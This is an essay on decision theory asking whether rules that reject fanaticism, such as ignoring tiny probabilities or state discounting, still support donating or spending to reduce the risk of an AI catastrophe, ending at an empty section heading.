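# Whether anti-fanatical decision theories still recommend reducing AI risk

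## Fanaticism and the expected-value argument for reducing AI risk

Decision theory studies how to choose when the results are uncertain. Its best-known rule is to maximise expected value: multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, add these up, and pick the option with the largest total. People who argue for spending money or political effort on preventing an AI catastrophe (human extinction, or an outcome about as bad and as permanent, caused by artificial intelligence) often rely on this rule. So many people could live in the future that even a slight reduction in the risk has enormous expected value. Critics reply that the same arithmetic would justify almost any gamble with a large enough prize, however unlikely the prize. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such gambles fanaticism. Those who find it absurd have proposed other rules, such as ignoring very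 small probabilities or capping how much any outcome can count. Whether reducing AI risk is still worthwhile under those rules is a separate question from whether the rules are correct, and the answer may depend on who is spending the money or effort.

### The argument and its premises

A prospect is an option together with its possible outcomes and their probabilities. "Save 1,000 people with probability 0.1, otherwise nobody" is a prospect. Its expected value, counting each life saved as one unit, is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100. Expected utility is the same sum taken over utilities, which Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, writes as

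EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o)

where X is the prospect, p(o) the probability of an outcome o, and u(o) its utility. Utility need not rise in proportion to value. Suppose the utility of saving n people is the square root of n. Saving 100 people for certain then has a utility of 10, while the prospect above has an expected utility of only about 3.2, although the two have the same expected value.

With those terms in hand, the argument for reducing AI risk goes like this:

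1. There is a real chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.
2. Some available acts lower that chance, if only by a tiny amount.
3. If no catastrophe happens, an enormous number of people may go on to live good lives.
4. Each extra good life adds the same amount of value, however many others there are.
5. One prospect is better than another if its expected value is higher.
6. So lowering the chance of an AI catastrophe, even by a tiny amount, is better than almost anything else one could do with the same resources.

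Premise 3 introduces the enormous future payoff. That payoff can decide the matter because its value never tapers off under premise 4, and under premise 5 one multiplies it by the probability of securing it, however small.

Kosonen cites estimates by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill of how many people are still to come. On one of their more conservative estimates, 10¹⁴, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (a probability of 10⁻⁸) is worth as much as saving a million lives. On their main estimate of 10²⁴ expected future lives, the same cut is worth as much as saving 10¹⁶ lives.

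A donor with $10,000 could expect to prevent about 2.7 deaths by paying for bednets. This is based on a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell, cited by Wilkinson (2022) in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, that the Against Malaria Foundation prevents one young child's death for about every $3,710 it receives. If those deaths are the only benefit of bednets we count, and we take the lower figure of 10¹⁴ future lives, a gift to AI safety has the higher expected value as long as its probability of averting a catastrophe is above one in 37 trillion. With 10²⁴ lives, the threshold falls to one in 3.7 × 10²³. It is hard to see how anybody could tell such a probability from zero, which is what bothers people about the argument. Probabilities this small do appear in the literature. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "most conservative"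 estimate implies that lowering the risk of a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects by one part in 10²⁴ is better than saving a hundred thousand lives directly.

### Pascal's mugging

Wilkinson defines fanaticism using two prospects. The safe one gives some value v for certain, and the risky one gives a value V with probability ε and nothing otherwise. Fanaticism is the view that for any v, and any ε above zero, some finite V makes the risky prospect better. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks that value has no upper limit is committed to fanaticism, since any V greater than v/ε makes the risky prospect better. Someone who maximises expected utility is committed to it only if utility has no upper limit.

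The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging, a story that Bostrom published in 2009. In Kosonen's version, a stranger tells Pascal that he is an Operator from the Seventh Dimension and will use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days there in return for ten livres. Pascal is nearly sure that the man is lying. But if he allows even one chance in 10¹⁵ that the offer is genuine, his expected gain is 1,000 happy days, which is well worth ten livres. Giving the offer a lower probability doesn't help, because the stranger can promise more days. Pascal could escape by giving the story a probability of exactly zero, but then, on the usual account of learning from evidence, no later observation could change his mind.

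A serious objection to the donor is that she reasons like Pascal in Pascal's mugging, who hands over ten livres for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. Rejecting fanaticism doesn't settle whether she should give. Fanaticism is the view that any probability above zero, however small, is worth choosing over a sure good if the payoff is large enough. Someone can reject that view, refuse the mugger, and still think that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction is worth a good deal of money. Whether a decision rule supports the donation depends on where and how it stops letting larger payoffs make up for smaller probabilities, and every stopping point has drawbacks.

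### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, illustrate that drawback with a chain of trades. A dying person holds a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

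| Trades made | Years on the ticket | Probability that it works | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 | 3.7 × 10⁹⁹⁹ |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ | about 10⁴⁹⁹⁷⁸ |

Every single trade looks like an improvement, yet somebody who makes all 50,000 of them has swapped a sure year of life for almost certain death that night. A theory of how good prospects are has to give way somewhere, and Beckstead and Thomas show that there are three places where it can:

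- A reckless theory endorses the whole chain. For any sure payoff, and any probability above zero, some finite payoff at that probability is better. This is very nearly what Wilkinson calls fanaticism.
- A timid theory stops the chain partway. For some payoff, and for some pair of probabilities as close together as one likes, no payoff at the lower probability, however large, is better than the original payoff at the higher one.
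- A non-transitive theory approves each trade and rejects the sum of them. It allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a theory is not timid, then from any point in the chain some further trade is an improvement, and a finite number of small steps takes the probability from 1 down to any positive value, however small. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

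Timidity is much harder to accept when the payoff is other people's lives than when it is one's own lifespan. It may seem the obvious choice for one's own lifespan, since it isn't crazy to think that the billionth year matters less than the first. Francis points out in *Summary*, a plain-language digest of the paper, that in a version where the payoff is lives saved, each further ticket multiplies the expected number of people saved by almost ten. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a raffle in which a winning ticket, with probability 0.1, triggers a mechanism that saves 1,000 people. A timid theorist might hold that this is no worse than saving any number of people with probability 0.099. But the mechanism would surely be better if it saved 10,000 people with a one percent failure rate, and still saved 999 when it failed. A second improvement changes those numbers to 100,000 and 998.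 After a thousand such improvements, the mechanism saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people with probability 0.099 and nobody when it fails, which is a prospect the theorist refused to rank above the original.

Timid theories also make the ranking of options depend on places that nobody can affect. Suppose a timid theorist sees no advantage in saving a vastly larger number of people with probability p over saving n people with a slightly higher probability, p + q. Suppose also that, in the outcomes covered by p, n of the people saved under either option live in a distant galaxy and will be fine whatever she does. She is then choosing between a tiny chance, q, of saving n people and a much larger chance, p, of saving vastly more, and she still sees no advantage in the second option.

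Recklessness has problems too. A reckless agent must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any guaranteed finite good. In the St Petersburg game, a player flips a coin until it lands tails and wins 2ⁿ years of life for n heads. A reckless agent must value this game above every payoff it could produce, even though each payoff is finite.

Every rule that avoids fanaticism and keeps transitivity is timid in some cases, including rules that ignore small probabilities and rules that cap utility. Giving extra weight to bad outcomes does not by itself avoid recklessness, because a small weight times an unbounded utility can still be arbitrarily large.

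### Why some philosophers accept fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks that, with fanaticism, "the cure is worse than the disease". His strongest argument, which he calls the Indology objection, starts with someone who judges that a particular long shot is no better than a particular safe option. She does not know how much good there was in the ancient Indus Valley civilisation. If her uncertainty has the right shape, with enough probability on extreme values, then adding that unknown quantity to both options makes the long shot at least as likely as the safe option to reach every level of total value, and more likely to reach some. Nearly everyone agrees that this makes an option better, so she must now prefer the long shot. Yet she knows that if archaeologists settled the question, she would return to her old judgement whatever they found, because a known amount of past value should not change the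 ranking. Wilkinson finds this far more absurd than fanaticism.

Russell is unconvinced by the Indology objection, with good reason. It relies on the principle that if one option would be no better than another whatever one learned, then it is no better now. Fanatics break this principle too. Take two separate gambles built like the St Petersburg game, one of them slightly more generous. Any payout from the generous gamble is no better than the other gamble still unplayed, yet the generous gamble was better beforehand. The premises of the objection therefore contradict each other. Russell finds the same pattern in the argument from distant galaxies. The general principle behind it counts against fanaticism, and only restricted versions, which are harder to motivate, support it. He says he does not know whether fanaticism is true. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, takes an intermediate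 position. He argues that nobody can reject fanatical choices across the board without giving up some very plausible principle, but his positive case supports only a weak form of fanaticism. So the donor's critics cannot treat anti-fanaticism as common ground, nor can the donor assume that fanaticism has been proven.

### Three probabilities and three actors

A popular defence of AI safety denies that the probabilities are small, but it relies on the probability of catastrophe, when the relevant one is the probability that your action prevents it. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that people who work in the field put the chance of human extinction within a decade at 10, 20 or 50 percent, and points out that people reason about 10 percent probabilities every day. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*,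 illustrates the difference between the two probabilities with an example. God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50 percent, but the offer is still a mugging because the chance that handing over your wallet changes the outcome is tiny.

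Three probabilities need to be distinguished. The probability of catastrophe is the chance that AI causes one at all. Kosonen cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in ten over the next century, and a figure of at least one in a thousand that Greaves and MacAskill regard as very conservative. The difference-making probability is the chance that a catastrophe would happen if an actor did nothing but not if the actor acted. It cannot exceed the probability of catastrophe, because an actor can only avert a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, but it can be smaller by any factor. The third is the chance that acting causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise happen. A reader replying to Thornley's post noted that safety work might do this, and an expected-value calculation has to subtract this chance from the difference-making probability.

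The argument also depends on the probability that averting the catastrophe has very long-lasting effects. Humanity might survive AI and die of something else a century later, or never grow much beyond its present size. Estimates of the future population tend to obscure this probability because they are often already expected values. A figure of 10²⁴ expected lives could come from a one-in-10,000 chance of 10²⁸ lives and almost none otherwise. Someone who ignores small probabilities could therefore accept that AI is very dangerous and that a given programme would help, but still disregard the enormous payoff in premise 3.

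How much these distinctions matter depends on whether the actor is the donor with $10,000, a $1 billion safety programme, or a society deciding whether to continue developing the most capable AI systems. As an invented example, suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent and the programme would lower it to 9.99 percent, a difference-making probability of one in 10,000. If influence scales with money, the donor's is one in a billion. If stopping development would remove the risk entirely, the society's is one in ten. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, the expected gain is 100,000 lives for the donor, ten billion for the programme and ten trillion for the society, so under expected value all three seem to have an overwhelming reason to act. Under a rule that ignores chances below one in a million, only the donor loses that reason. Stopping development would also mean giving up whatever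 good the technology might have done, including any protection against other disasters, so a society that cares most about the worst outcomes has to judge which option could lead to them.

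## Probability thresholds and the likelihood of an AI catastrophe

Pascal could refuse the mugger by ignoring any sufficiently unlikely outcome. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this approach in 1714 to deal with the St Petersburg game. In the translation that Kosonen quotes, he wrote that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". Bernoulli also saw the difficulty of deciding how small is small enough. Applied to AI, his proposal implies that if a catastrophe is improbable enough, nobody needs to spend anything on preventing it, however many future lives depend on avoiding it.

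### Naive discounting

Kosonen calls the simplest version of the idea naive discounting. It needs a threshold probability, t. For each option, one drops every outcome less likely than t, scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to one, and takes the expected utility of what remains:

EUₜ(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o) ÷ Σ p(o)

Both sums include only the outcomes with p(o) ≥ t. Dividing by the second sum rescales the probabilities of these outcomes so that they add up to 1, so the agent reasons as if she had learned that none of the dropped outcomes will happen. One option is at least as good as another if its EUₜ is at least as high.

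Suppose the chance of catastrophe is only one in 100,000 and the $1 billion safety programme would halve it. If survival is worth 10¹⁴ lives and a catastrophe is worth nothing, the programme's expected gain is 500 million lives. But with a threshold of one in 10,000, the possibility of catastrophe is ignored with or without the programme. Survival is then treated as certain either way, so only the programme's cost matters.

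In the earlier invented example, the chance of catastrophe is about 10 percent, so no outcome is improbable enough to be ignored, and the programme is worth as much under naive discounting as under expected value. The same is true of the donor's $10,000, despite its one-in-a-billion chance of averting the catastrophe, because the threshold applies to the probability of each outcome and not to the difference the gift makes. So under naive discounting it hardly matters whether a society or a single donor is acting.

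The rule gives odd results near the threshold. Suppose a programme lowers the risk from one in 9,000 to one in 11,000, a reduction of a little under a fifth. With a threshold of one in 10,000, the rule treats the remaining risk as zero, so it values the programme as if it had removed all the risk, about 5.5 times the actual reduction. The rule would then assign no value to a second programme that eliminated the remaining risk, even though that programme would save more than four times as many lives in expectation as the first.

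Naive discounting also violates dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as good however things turn out and better in some cases. Suppose one option has a tiny chance of saving a life and is otherwise identical to an option that is certain to save nobody. The first is better, but the rule ranks them as equal because it ignores the tiny chance. Letting the ignored outcomes break ties fixes this case, but Kosonen finds that the revised rule still violates dominance in more complicated ones.

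### How small is small enough?

The French naturalist Buffon proposed in a 1777 essay that any hope or fear with a probability below about one in 10,000 should count as zero (translated by Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010, as *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*). He reasoned that people fear death most, so a probability too small to make anyone fear death is too small to matter in general. His mortality tables gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would live through the next day, and men of that age don't worry about dying before tomorrow. If a man insisted on buying a ticket every day in a lottery with one prize and 10,000 losing tickets, Buffon suggested offering him an even bet that he would die before he won.

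The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli wrote to Buffon that the mortality tables include people who are already ill and presumably afraid. He thought the principle implied a threshold of one in 100,000. Buffon granted that a healthy man's odds are somewhat better than the tables suggest, but saw little need for a threshold that low. The French mathematician Condorcet settled on one in 144,768. According to Kosonen, this is the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, and Condorcet thought that such a difference would worry nobody.

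These arguments do not fully justify the threshold. A daily risk of one in 10,190 adds up to about 3.5 percent over a year, and many people who don't worry about dying on any given day still buy life insurance. Buffon himself considered the case of a man who accepts a large deposit from a friend and makes a written note of it the same day, as though he might die overnight. He answered that people often do more for others than for themselves, and that the man writes the note out of honesty towards the owner. That may be right, but it makes his threshold harder to defend when applied to AI, where most of the lives at stake belong to other people.

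The philosopher Bradley Monton is the best-known recent defender of ignoring small probabilities. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), he argues that people who maximise expected utility in the St Petersburg game or Pascal's mugging will very probably end up "poor and on death's door" for no good reason. His own threshold is about one in 2 quadrillion (5 × 10⁻¹⁶), roughly the chance that a fair coin lands tails fifty times in a row. He thinks the threshold is subjective within a wide range, though one in two would be irrational and some astronomically small number would be unreasonable.

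Monton's threshold is too low to stop the Pascal of the earlier example from handing over his ten livres, because he gave the stranger one chance in 10¹⁵, which is twice that threshold. Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times higher than Monton's and would easily stop him. No theory determines which threshold between them to use. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Hey and colleagues quote, thought there would usually be no good theoretical reason to choose 10⁻⁵ over 10⁻¹⁰.

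Regulators call a risk "de minimis" if it is too small to justify the resources needed to control it. According to the University of Delaware's *Concept of a De Minimis Risk*, American agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often set this threshold at one extra chance in a million of harm over a 70-year lifetime. The FDA relied on the idea when it tried to approve two dyes that had caused cancer in laboratory animals, arguing that a lifetime risk below one in a million was generally de minimis.

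But the regulators' figure is a risk to each individual. If each of eight billion people ran a one-in-a-million risk, about 8,000 would come to harm. A one-in-a-million chance that everybody dies has the same expected number of victims, but almost certainly nobody would be harmed, and otherwise everyone would die. A standard designed for the first kind of risk may not suit the second. Regulators also do not always treat a very small risk as zero. Under *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, advice from Britain's Health and Safety Executive on major accident hazards, a firm whose risks are "broadly acceptable" may still have to show that it follows up-to-date codes and good practice.

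Everyday precautions also cast doubt on Buffon's threshold. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fatal crashes from engine failure are far rarer, yet pilots rehearse for them and most passengers are glad that they do. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* discusses a similar argument by Greaves and MacAskill, who point out that wearing a seatbelt or a helmet isn't fanatical. The post agrees about seatbelts, but denies that this makes it intuitive to accept arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff. That seems correct, because fastening a seatbelt takes almost no effort. The example shows that a one-in-a-million chance can be worth some effort, but not how much.

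### The Low Risks Argument

Kosonen uses the term "Low Risks Argument" for the claim that existential catastrophes are so improbable that we should treat their probability as zero when evaluating our options. (An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case.) The argument needs a time period, since humanity will almost certainly go extinct eventually. Kosonen considers the next hundred years and replies that the risks in that period are well above any reasonable threshold for ignoring them.

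For AI, she relies on Ord's estimate of one in ten, Greaves and MacAskill's of one in a thousand, and a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2018. The survey's median estimate was a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This estimate has no time limit, but the same researchers gave even odds that such machines would exist by 2061. The last four columns of the table give the factor by which each estimate would have to shrink to reach each threshold.

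| Estimate of AI catastrophe | Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | De minimis: 1 in 1,000,000 | Monton: 1 in 2 × 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord (2020): 1 in 10 | 1,000 | about 14,500 | 100,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Survey median (2018): 1 in 20 | 500 | about 7,200 | 50,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Greaves and MacAskill (2021): 1 in 1,000 | 10 | about 145 | 1,000 | 2 × 10¹² |

All three estimates predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so they are poor evidence about current systems. But the table does show how low a probability defenders of the Low Risks Argument have to defend. It must be below 0.01 percent at Buffon's threshold and below 0.0001 percent at the regulators' threshold. It isn't enough to think that people who worry about AI exaggerate the risk, even by a lot, because a present-day estimate of half a percent, a twentieth of Ord's figure, would still be fifty times Buffon's threshold.

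The argument is stronger for some other dangers. Kosonen calculates the chance that an asteroid at least ten kilometres wide will cause human extinction in the next hundred years as about one in 15 billion, which is below every threshold in the table except Monton's. The estimates she cites for an extinction-level pandemic range from one in 600,000 to one in 50, so whether the argument applies to pandemics depends on which estimate one accepts. She also mentions doubts about the higher estimates in general. Luisa Rodriguez, for example, has argued that humanity would probably recover from a catastrophe that fell short of extinction, and that for many threats it is hard to imagine a single sudden event that kills everyone. These points are good reasons to lower an estimate, but it is much less clear that they justify lowering it a thousandfold.

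The Low Risks Argument can be rescued in one awkward way, by measuring the risk per day. A one-in-ten risk spread evenly over a century is roughly one in 350,000 per day. Buffon's threshold was itself a daily risk, and even Ord's estimate falls below it when measured this way. Kosonen thinks that any acceptable way of dividing up outcomes must not imply that we should ignore a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe. This seems right, but naive discounting does not itself provide an acceptable way to divide them.

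### Can we compare these estimates with a threshold at all?

Buffon took his number from records of deaths. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, so an estimate like Ord's rests on judgement, and critics object that it could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude. On this view, comparing the estimate with a threshold is a mistake, because we have no real idea which side the risk falls on.

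Some people ignore small probabilities because they distrust their own estimates. A reader of *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with Kosonen, recalls believing as a child that accidentally breaking an atom would set off a nuclear explosion. Without a habit of ignoring remote possibilities, the reader says, it would have been sensible to try very hard not to move. This is a fair defence of the habit, but it only applies to estimates that are small to begin with. The estimates in the table are large. If we distrust them, we need a reason other than the threshold to replace them with much smaller ones.

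One reply to the objection is to include the distrust in the estimate. Suppose a sceptic thinks the pessimists are probably confused, but gives them a 1 percent chance of being right that the risk is one in ten. Even if she thinks there is otherwise no risk, her overall probability of catastrophe is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, which is ten times Buffon's threshold. To get below it, she would have to give the pessimists less than one chance in a thousand of being right, and to get below the regulators' threshold, less than one in 100,000. We aren't normally that confident that a conclusion is false just because we think the argument for it is badly supported.

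A sceptic can still conclude from more moderate assumptions that the probability of an AI catastrophe is low enough to ignore. She might think that even the pessimists, if they reasoned well, would put it at only one in a thousand, and give them a 5 percent chance of being right. Her own probability is then one in 20,000, which is below Buffon's threshold for ignoring a risk but above Condorcet's. This is probably the most defensible form of the Low Risks Argument as applied to AI, but it depends heavily on choosing one of the highest thresholds anyone has proposed.

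She could also apply the threshold to theories instead of outcomes. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes between rounding down a low objective chance, such as the chance of fifty tails in a row, and rounding down a low credence that reflects uncertainty about what the world is like. Somebody who rounds down only the second kind might dismiss the theory that AI could wipe out humanity, along with the high risk it implies, because she finds the theory itself too unlikely. But her credence in the theory would have to be very low, since 1 percent, or even one in a thousand, is still above Buffon's threshold.

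The objection has more force when a person's range of reasonable estimates straddles the threshold. Suppose she can't say whether the risk is nearer one in 5,000 or one in 20,000. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, moving from the first estimate to the second reduces the expected value of averting the catastrophe from 20 billion lives to five billion, but under Buffon's threshold the value falls to zero. She would need to know the risk to within a factor of about two before she could rely on the rule, and nobody knows the risk from AI that precisely.

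## The probability that one actor makes the difference

A high risk of disaster does not by itself give anyone a reason to act. Thornley made this point in April 2026 with his story of God's coin toss. People who defend their work on AI safety by citing a high risk of catastrophe must also show that they have a decent chance of averting it.

Thornley thinks anti-fanatical decision theories still recommend reducing AI risk. He argues that the outcome is still open and that you are at most about four degrees of separation from the people who will shape it, such as presidents and the heads of AI companies, so you can influence them through a chain of people. He concludes that your chance of making the difference is far higher than "1 in a bajillion".

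Even if only four links connect you to a leader, your influence weakens at each one. Suppose each person has a one-in-ten chance of swaying the next, and a leader who changes course has a one-in-ten chance of preventing a catastrophe by doing so. Your chance of preventing it is then one in 100,000. If each of those chances is one in a hundred instead, yours is one in ten billion. These numbers are invented, but neither set is obviously wrong, so you can't infer much from being close to powerful people about whether your chance is above or below a given threshold.

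### Estimating the donor's chance

Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism, roughly the view that the most important effects of our actions are those on the far future. Her test case is a donor with $10,000. Her assumptions about AI come from Greaves and MacAskill, who estimate in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that there is at least a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would cut that risk by at least 1 percent of its size. The calculation has four steps:

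1. Without the spending, the risk is 0.001.
2. A $1 billion programme removes a hundredth of it, which is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.
3. The donor's $10,000 is one 100,000th of $1 billion.
4. If her effect is in proportion to her money, she lowers the risk by 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Kosonen puts the cost of saving a life with bednets at a little over $4,000, so $10,000 saves about 2.5 lives. A one-in-ten-billion chance of averting a catastrophe saves as many lives in expectation if 25 billion future lives depend on averting it. If 10¹⁴ future lives do, a $10,000 gift to AI safety with that chance of success saves 10,000 lives in expectation, about 4,000 times as many as the bednets.

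The inputs have little evidence behind them. Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and the 1 percent reduction is their own judgement. They also say their argument depends on how neglected the problem is. When they wrote, the only major foundation with AI safety as a key focus was spending under $30 million a year on it. If the best opportunities get funded first, a gift made after the field has grown will achieve less. However, replacing the 0.1 percent risk with the 5 percent median from the survey of AI researchers would make both results fifty times larger.

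The figure of one in ten billion assumes that influence is proportional to money, and is best read as an average over many gifts of $10,000. Most such gifts probably change nothing important, but an occasional one allows an organisation to hire somebody who turns out to matter. The donor can't tell in advance which gifts will matter.

| Threshold | $1 billion programme (1 in 100,000) | $10,000 donor (1 in 10 billion) |
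|---|---|---|
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | 10 times too small | 1 million times too small |
| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | 1.4 times the threshold | about 69,000 times too small |
| De minimis: 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 times the threshold | 10,000 times too small |
| Monton: 1 in 2 × 10¹⁵ | 20 billion times the threshold | 200,000 times the threshold |

The programme passes every threshold except Buffon's, while the donor passes only Monton's. Even if an AI catastrophe were certain, the same calculation would give her only a one in ten million chance of averting it, still a tenth of the regulators' threshold. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends acting on chances as low as one in a million but calls 10⁻¹⁰, the donor's figure, "reasonably pascalian".

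### State discounting and the No Difference Argument

Naive discounting would not tell the donor to keep her money, because a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe is probable enough to count. To make her small influence count against the gift, a rule has to ignore improbable states instead of improbable outcomes. A state of the world is a way things might be that settles what each available option would lead to. Kosonen calls the resulting rule state discounting. One drops every state less likely than the threshold t, scales up the probabilities of the rest, and takes the expected utility:

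EUₜ(X) = Σ p(s) · u(X, s) ÷ Σ p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of a state s, u(X, s) is the utility of choosing X in that state, and both sums include only the states with p(s) ≥ t. If two options tie, the one with the higher ordinary expected utility is preferred.

The rule also needs a way of dividing the possibilities into states. In baseline state discounting, one takes each option separately and compares it with doing nothing. Kosonen divides the donor's possibilities into three states:

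| State | Probability | If she gives to AI safety | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom regardless | about 0.001 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Doom only if she does nothing | 10⁻¹⁰ | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| No doom regardless | about 0.999 | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |

Any threshold above one in ten billion removes the middle row. The last two columns are then identical, so the gift is worth no more than doing nothing, except as a tie-breaker. Adding more future lives makes no difference, because they would only raise the stakes in the removed row. Kosonen assumes for simplicity that money spent on bednets saves two lives for certain. There is then only one state, so the rule counts both lives in full and the donor should buy bednets.

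According to what Kosonen calls the No Difference Argument, the chance of making a difference to whether an existential catastrophe happens is so small that one should ignore it. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, she describes this as the strongest of the three objections to longtermism that she considers, and it seems much stronger than the Low Risks Argument. One can accept it and still believe that AI is extremely dangerous.

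The rule also allows people to ignore small risks that they create. Kosonen's table has no row in which the gift causes a catastrophe, but if it had one with a low enough probability, the donor would ignore that row too. A company could likewise ignore the risk from a new product that raised the chance of human extinction by one in ten billion. A million such products would together raise it by about one in 10,000, but the rule would give none of the companies a reason to stop.

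State discounting also has trouble ranking options consistently. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5 percent and the threshold is 2 percent, which is implausibly high but keeps the numbers simple. Bednets save two people. A pure safety project lowers the risk to 3 percent. A mixed project lowers it to 4 percent and saves one person. If the donor compares these options two at a time, instead of comparing each with doing nothing, she goes round in a circle:

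- Pure safety beats bednets, because it has a 2 percent chance of averting a catastrophe, which is just large enough to count.
- Bednets beat the mixed project, because its 1 percent chance doesn't count, and saving two people is better than saving one.
- The mixed project beats pure safety, because they differ in risk by only 1 percent, and the mixed project saves somebody for certain.

Whichever option she picks, she prefers another. She can avoid this cycle by comparing all three at once, but that splits the 2 percent state into two states of 1 percent each, both below the threshold, so she chooses bednets. Adding the mixed project, which she doesn't choose, has reversed her preference between the other two.

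Comparing each option with doing nothing avoids both problems in this example, but it can violate dominance. Kosonen imagines two space programmes that might extend humanity's future beyond the billion years left on Earth. Programme 1 has a 3 percent chance of extending it to two billion years and a 2 percent chance of extending it to five billion. Programme 2 has a 4 percent chance of two billion and a 1 percent chance of five billion. The programmes do equally well except in one event, with a probability of 1 percent, where Programme 1 gives five billion years and Programme 2 gives two billion, so Programme 1 is plainly better. But if the threshold is just over 2 percent, and one groups states by how long humanity lasts, the rule ignores the five-billion-year futures of both programmes and scores Programme 1 at 1.03 billion years and Programme 2 at 1.04 billion.

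These failures count against state discounting as a general theory of rational choice, but they don't fully answer the No Difference Argument. Someone might agree that state discounting needs repair, or that Kosonen's three states are only one of many ways to divide the possibilities, and still feel that a one-in-ten-billion chance is too small to act on.

### Many defences, each nearly useless

Kosonen's more general reply concerns what happens when many people reason this way. Suppose an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless something stops it, and there are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it and a small cost to fire. To use invented numbers, if there are ten million systems, each with an independent chance of one in two million, and they all fire, the chance that at least one hits is over 99 percent. But if every operator ignores probabilities below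 one in a million, each ignores the chance that her own system will make the difference and considers only the cost of firing, so nobody fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits the Earth.

The philosopher Derek Parfit used the term Each-We Dilemmas for such cases, where people who each do better by a theory's own standards do worse together. Rules that ignore improbable outcomes lead to a version of this problem. If many asteroids are approaching, each very unlikely to hit, and each operator can target only one, every operator who follows such a rule will ignore her own asteroid, even though one will probably hit.

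A more ordinary example is donating to buy bednets. If bednets save one life per $4,000, a million people who each give 25 cents save about 62 lives, and each person has roughly a 1 in 16,000 chance of saving anybody. Under Buffon's threshold, none of them has a reason to give, so if they all followed it, those lives would not be saved.

Kosonen thinks people who ignore small probabilities can avoid these dilemmas only by accepting a principle she calls collective difference-making. Under this principle, each person should take other people's choices into account and ask whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. One way to follow it is to set the threshold for ignoring probabilities low enough that the dilemmas don't arise. Another is to reason as if one faced everybody's choices in turn, and to ignore one's own small chance only if the combined chance is also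 below the threshold.

The principle wouldn't justify Pascal in paying the mugger. Even if a huge number of people met the same mugger, the chance that at least one of them would get the reward is no larger than if only Pascal had met him, because either the man has magical powers or he doesn't. The asteroid systems are different because each shot has a separate chance of success. AI safety is in between. Different research projects can succeed or fail separately, but they all depend on common facts, such as whether anyone can make very capable AI systems safe with the available methods. Adding more donors therefore raises the combined chance of success only up to a limit.

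Kosonen's donor benefits from the principle if her group is large enough. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, she and the other donors to a $1 billion programme together have one chance in 100,000 of averting it, which is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's. If the risk is 5 percent, the group's chance is one in 2,000, which is above both thresholds.

Kosonen concludes that the No Difference Argument fails either way. If collective difference-making is plausible, the donor should count her gift as part of a larger effort. If it is not, discounting small probabilities leads groups into avoidable disasters, which makes discounting implausible. The second claim is less secure than the first, because a defender of discounting could reply that a rule for individuals does not have to produce good results when everyone follows it. But expected value theory needs no such defense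 in the asteroid case, since it recommends that each operator fire as long as the sacrifice is small enough, without any special principle about groups.

### Whose chances should she count?

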